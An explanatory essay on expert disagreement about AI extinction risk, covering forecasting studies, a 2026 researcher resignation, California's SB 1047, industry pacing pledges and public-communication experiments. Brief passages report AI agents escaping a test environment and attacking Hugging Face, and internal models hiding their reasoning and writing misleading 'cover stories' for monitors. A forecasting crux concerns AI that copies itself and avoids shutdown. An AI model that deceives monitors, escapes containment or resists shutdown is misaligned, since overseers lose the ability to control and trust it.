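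In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record, put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion had not brought the groups to agreement, so the institute designed a second exchange to find out why.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024, describes a study of 22 people, 11 of them concerned about AI and 11 sceptical. Most of the concerned group were experts on AI, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read arguments, wrote replies, talked to one another and revised their forecasts.

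At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried, but that group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. For each candidate, they estimated how likely a "yes" was by 2030 and how each answer would change their forecast of catastrophe. The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

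A simplified example shows why this number is so low. Suppose the concerned group, now at 20%, would move to 30% after a "yes" and 15% after a "no", and thinks a "yes" has a one-in-three chance. The sceptics, now at 0.12%, would move to 1% after a "yes" and stay near 0.1% after a "no". A "yes" would make the sceptics' estimate about eight times higher but still widen the gap between the groups from about 20 percentage points to 29. A "no" would narrow it to about 15. Using the concerned group's odds of a "yes", the average gap afterwards would be 19.6 points, almost the same as before.

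The participants agreed about more than these figures suggest. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly all economically useful work by 2100. Their forecasts were also much closer when they were asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, with a median of 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics therefore thought that powerful AI was possible and could do harm, but, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expected change to come more slowly and people to have time to respond.

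The institute found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other's arguments. The sceptics thought a claim as extraordinary as human extinction within decades needed very strong evidence, and they gave weight to how rarely such predictions have come true. The concerned group thought creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough by itself that the sceptics should have to explain why it would go well. After eight weeks of reading the same material, the two groups still disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

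## How the disagreement shapes public debate

The forecasters in that study argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds. Most people learn about the same dispute from a headline or a social media post, usually without the definitions, dates and doubts that researchers attach to their claims. In September 2026, one such post reached more people than any earlier warning from a researcher.

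### A resignation that people noticed

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself. He said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

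Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the time-ordered ID numbers X gives posts. Two other Anthropic researchers, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, backed Coxon within about six hours.

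Coxon's post had more than 90 million views after a day, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, and eventually 171 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Some reports treated Coxon's view count as a number of people, but a person who scrolls past a post twice counts as two views. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 790,000 likes after five days, or about one for every 214 views.

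The message was not new, so something else must explain most of the difference in reach. paddo credits the replies, because one employee's claim is easy to dismiss, but this time senior colleagues confirmed it while still working there. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports some other theories: the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the public was already worried about jobs and data centres.

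Coxon had also prepared well. He told CNN he had revised the posts several times with a friend and wanted the story to go "a bit viral". He had asked about ten people to share it, and within ten minutes the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo shared it with his 50,000 followers. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the first post. This planning helps explain the first hour, but many carefully planned posts don't reach 171 million views. The other explanations are all plausible, and a single episode cannot show how much each contributed.

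### What "more than 10%" meant

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how people inside and outside the companies understood Hubinger's figure differently. Among AI researchers, a 10% chance of doom can mean that nobody knows what an unprecedented technology will do. To people outside, it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to prevent it.

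Two estimates of 10% can rest on very different evidence. Suppose one type of aircraft has crashed on 10 of its 100 flights. After ten more flights without a crash, its crash rate is still about 9%. Another type has never flown, and an engineer puts its risk of crashing at 10% because she cannot rule out a serious design error. Ten safe flights might bring her estimate below 1%. Hubinger's figure is much more like the engineer's estimate, and readers who took it for a crash rate missed that good research could change it a great deal.

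The public still understood what mattered most for a decision. As far as anyone can tell, a passenger who has to board today faces a 10% risk in both cases. Someone who thinks developers must show that a system is safe can treat the engineer's ignorance as a reason not to board. The public's reaction was closer to Stuart Russell's rule than to a misunderstanding of probability.

The details that people left out when repeating Hubinger's remarks were more important. He had also said that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The Boeing comparison keeps this distinction because it concerns the next generation of aircraft, but a reader who saw only "AI could kill all humans" might well have thought he meant existing chatbots.

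The summary of paddo's post also changed the time frame. Hubinger gave his figure for the next ten years, but the summary has him saying that the risk is over 10% "this decade", which ends in a little over four years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4.3 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Coxon's post referred to the end of the decade but gave no probability.

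Survey results also lose detail in public debate. TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, interviewed Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher said the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". His figure matched one of the 2023 survey's four medians, but the other three were 5%, and the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

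### What politicians did with it

Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg notes that none of the earlier resignations brought such a quick response from both parties.

The best-known proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, said on 9 September that he would soon introduce it, but he had been working on it before Coxon resigned. The episode changed how he argued for the bill. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future. Hubinger's reply was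 useful to Sanders, even if it did not affect the contents of the bill, because a politician who wants a ban would rather quote a current Anthropic manager than a campaigner.

Cruz's remark shows that the warning had got his attention, but not that it would change the law. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that Sanders later proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, and that a Democratic congresswoman had joined him in calling for a ban.

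### California's bill of 2024

Two years earlier, researchers had argued over SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

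Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, joined Russell in supporting the bill. In a letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the three called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also urged the governor to sign it. Supporters like Russell were the most inclined to put the burden of proof on developers, but the bill required far less than his limit on extinction risk. An early version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Legislators later replaced this with "reasonable care", which a developer might be able to show without knowing whether the model was safe.

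The bill's opponents had different reasons. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought it rested on an illusion of existential risk that a few think tanks promoted and most researchers rejected. This fits his view that engineers will make AI safe as they develop it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued mainly that the bill would reduce AI's benefits. She feared that companies would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what others did with them, and that universities and small firms would suffer most.

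Andrew Ng, a Stanford researcher, said that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or guide a bomb. Nobody asks the motor's maker to guarantee that it will never end up in a bomb. The comparison suits tools that people operate directly better than agents that can act on their own, such as one that breaks out of a test environment.

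Anthropic's objection was closer to the dispute about evidence. It argued that the science of AI safety was too new for a regulator to prescribe tests or punish companies before any harm had occurred. It wanted companies to try different safety plans and face liability if a poor plan led to a disaster. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Formal verification was hardly an issue because the bill did not require anyone to prove a model safe.

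Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His message adopted much of Ng's argument. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, not on whether anyone used them in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He added that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, which resembles Anthropic's concern. He did not adopt LeCun's argument, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

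These are better reasons for a broader law than for no law. If small models are also dangerous, legislators could have covered them. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened the point about settings, because OpenAI's agents were in a test and had not been deployed. SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, though, since a breach at one company falls far short of the harms the bill defined.

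It is hard to know whether the researchers persuaded Newsom or gave him respectable reasons for a decision he would have made anyway. He began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, several of which had lobbied against the bill. Experts clearly influenced the law he signed later. Newsom asked Li and two other academics to help design a better approach, and their working group published its recommendations in June 2025. SB 53, which he signed that September, drew on those recommendations and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

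### From the employees' letter to the accord

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg writes that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and that the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. So the idea of slowing down together was well established in the companies two months before Coxon resigned.

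On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Kleine Zeitung reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed him in writing.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But as paddo points out, the essay says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, while Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving them might be necessary. paddo concludes that the two never disagreed about the facts, only about who should be in charge. This goes a little too far, because Amodei's position depends on the belief that Anthropic's rivals would do worse if Anthropic stopped, which is a factual claim that Coxon may well reject.

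The timing suggests that Coxon prompted the essay but does not prove it. The essay might already have been in preparation for weeks, since four other technology leaders endorsed it so quickly. Its effects are easier to trace. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and by November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors.

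Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September he suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can be careful on its own when it finds a problem. It does not address the case that worries Amodei, in which stopping would let a less careful rival take the lead.

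Donald Trump also refused to slow the industry down. According to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. TVW reports that he wants the United States to win the AI race against China and has signed orders to limit state regulation. He prefers that developers voluntarily let American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It includes the outside review that the employees and Amodei had asked for, but not an agreed pace. Trump could therefore sign it without changing his mind about slowing down.

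### The November quarrel

On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described staff doubts about the companies' most powerful internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. The most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

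Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only the results of their work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That point is a strong objection to relying on secrecy, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

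The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how many employees hold each view. More than two dozen is a large number of sources for a news report, but a very small share of the two companies' employees. The report still had an immediate effect on some politicians. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* records that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. Casar was responding to the report itself, so its influence on what he said is documented, though not any influence on law.

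On 23 November, in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global framework for AI risks within a year. Business Standard gave his appeal as an example of fresh calls for safeguards prompted by the latest developments. Guterres may have had the summer's incidents in mind, but he can't have been reacting to Mills's report, which she published the next day. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price on the day the report appeared, but nothing in the coverage shows that the report was the cause.

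The next day, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a second argument. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but Mills reported that many of its employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that some think people should.

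In February, Amodei told the New York Times that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary to defend democracies. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

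In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei opposes handing government over to AI, but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable for many tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because it will save lives. He also wants limits on AI that develops more powerful AI.

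Crash records can show whether he is right about driving. Nobody has comparable records for an AI that allocates a country's income. People would also have reason to object to such an AI even if it did the job well, because they would lose their say in how their society is run.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is a good one, but some of his earlier remarks blur it, because an AI that distributes resources is doing something very close to governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that his reply did not address what he had said before, and that he did not say where the limit on self-improving AI should be. Where to set that limit is a fairly urgent question, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's share prospectus.

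He also made a fair criticism of his rivals, writing that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". OpenAI and Meta also want AI to do more work with less supervision. Altman said, according to The Straits Times, that a cure for cancer in return for all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch". Most people would agree, but nobody had proposed that trade. It is harder to decide how much autonomy to give an AI that is looking for the cure, and the rivals may not disagree much about that.

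### Experiments on readers

Many researchers who study present harms, such as biased software and disinformation, fear that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

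The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which generally concerned participants much more. The samples were large enough to take the lack of a drop in worry about immediate harms seriously. For example, a comparison between two groups of 900 people would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small.

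Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured people's worries after they had read some headlines. The results are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms. The experiments could not show what happens over weeks of coverage like that of September 2026, or whether a legislature that spends its time on superintelligence also passes a law on biased hiring software. The warnings might still crowd out other laws, because committees have limited time for hearings.

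Experiments on expert disagreement come mainly from other subjects. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments, mostly on climate change and genetically modified food. Telling people that scientists agree raised their estimate of the agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. An average person who received the message would score higher than about 71% of those who had not on the first measure, and higher than about 55% on the second.

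Disagreement among experts seems to reduce public trust and support for policy. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even modest dissent among scientists made Americans less willing to support environmental regulation. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 studies in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* and found that reports of conflict among experts tended to reduce trust and belief, while stating a margin of error or a probability usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

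*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) also found, in five experiments with 5,780 people, that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. These results would be mildly good news for a researcher who wants to give an honest probability. But the experiments used measured figures such as unemployment. A p(doom) is a personal judgement, and people may react differently when they learn that it wasn't measured.

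The results on regulation may not apply to AI either. In climate science a large majority agrees, and dissent gives people a reason to think the danger is less certain than they had heard. AI researchers have no such majority. If half of a group of engineers said a bridge was safe and half said it might collapse, most people would want the bridge closed. Visible disagreement about AI could therefore increase support for regulation.

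### A few loud voices

In 2024, LeCun complained that a small number of people had made extinction seem like the field's main concern. Some sociologists support this complaint. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that "a few powerful voices" dominate the debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats. They contrast this with their survey, in which only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

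O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers and the British public worry about similar things. Both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. They differed much more on the benefits. In a 2023 British poll, 28% of the public thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, about three times the share among researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues suspect that the current debate puts people off taking part, though their survey did not test this.

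The complaint is fair about who gets heard. Reporters quoted Hubinger, Hinton and Musk far more often than any of the thousands of researchers who worry mainly about fraud or bad data. But the AI Impacts survey and the July letter suggest that many others share the opinions of these three, even if they are unrepresentative.

A related objection is that the people who get heard may know little about the subject. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Coxon did work on pretraining, and he had been at Anthropic for only a few months. Kleine Zeitung, citing the Washington Post, says he arrived in May, while paddo says July. Hubinger's support largely answers the objection, since his job is aligning AI.

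O'Donovan and colleagues offer a better reason for caution. Sociologists have found that people who work directly on a technology are often less certain about it than people one step away, such as managers and promoters. Confident predictions from chief executives therefore deserve particular suspicion, whether they are about curing cancer or the end of the world. A researcher who gives a wide range or admits to having no plan is more like the people who work directly on the technology.

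### Whose interests the warnings serve

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing by Anthropic, weeks before a share sale that might value the company at $2 trillion. But influential figures such as Geoffrey Hinton had given similar odds for years.

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. He writes that a machine that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle a task like answering emails. Investors have put enormous sums into AI and want to believe that it is the most powerful technology in history.

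Serazio allows that the effect may be unintended, so showing that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere would not refute him. But he would need evidence that warnings make people buy more AI or pay more for the shares, and he offers only an interpretation. Customers might just as easily avoid a company whose own staff say it has no plan for controlling its product. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately annoyed by talk of handing decisions to machines because they fear it is feeding a public backlash.

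The theory that the warnings are deliberate marketing fits Coxon especially poorly, because he accused his employer of acting irresponsibly and, according to paddo, left before any of his shares had vested. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, which would be an expensive decision if those concerns were only marketing. Anthropic did list "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, but companies list risks there largely to protect themselves from lawsuits.

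Another version of the complaint is that large companies stress catastrophe because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors. If that had been their plan in 2024, they should have welcomed SB 1047, a bill that would have raised the cost of building frontier models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after getting amendments. Their interests may have changed since, as OpenAI now asks for global rules. Tom's Hardware points out that the safety bill Anthropic has proposed applies only to harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would exclude nearly everything that has gone wrong so far.

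People who play down the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but he dismissed the fears as a distraction. He may be right, and he would also lose a lot of money if customers stopped training models. Because alarm and reassurance can both be profitable, an expert's interests are a reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but they are only weak evidence that the expert is wrong.
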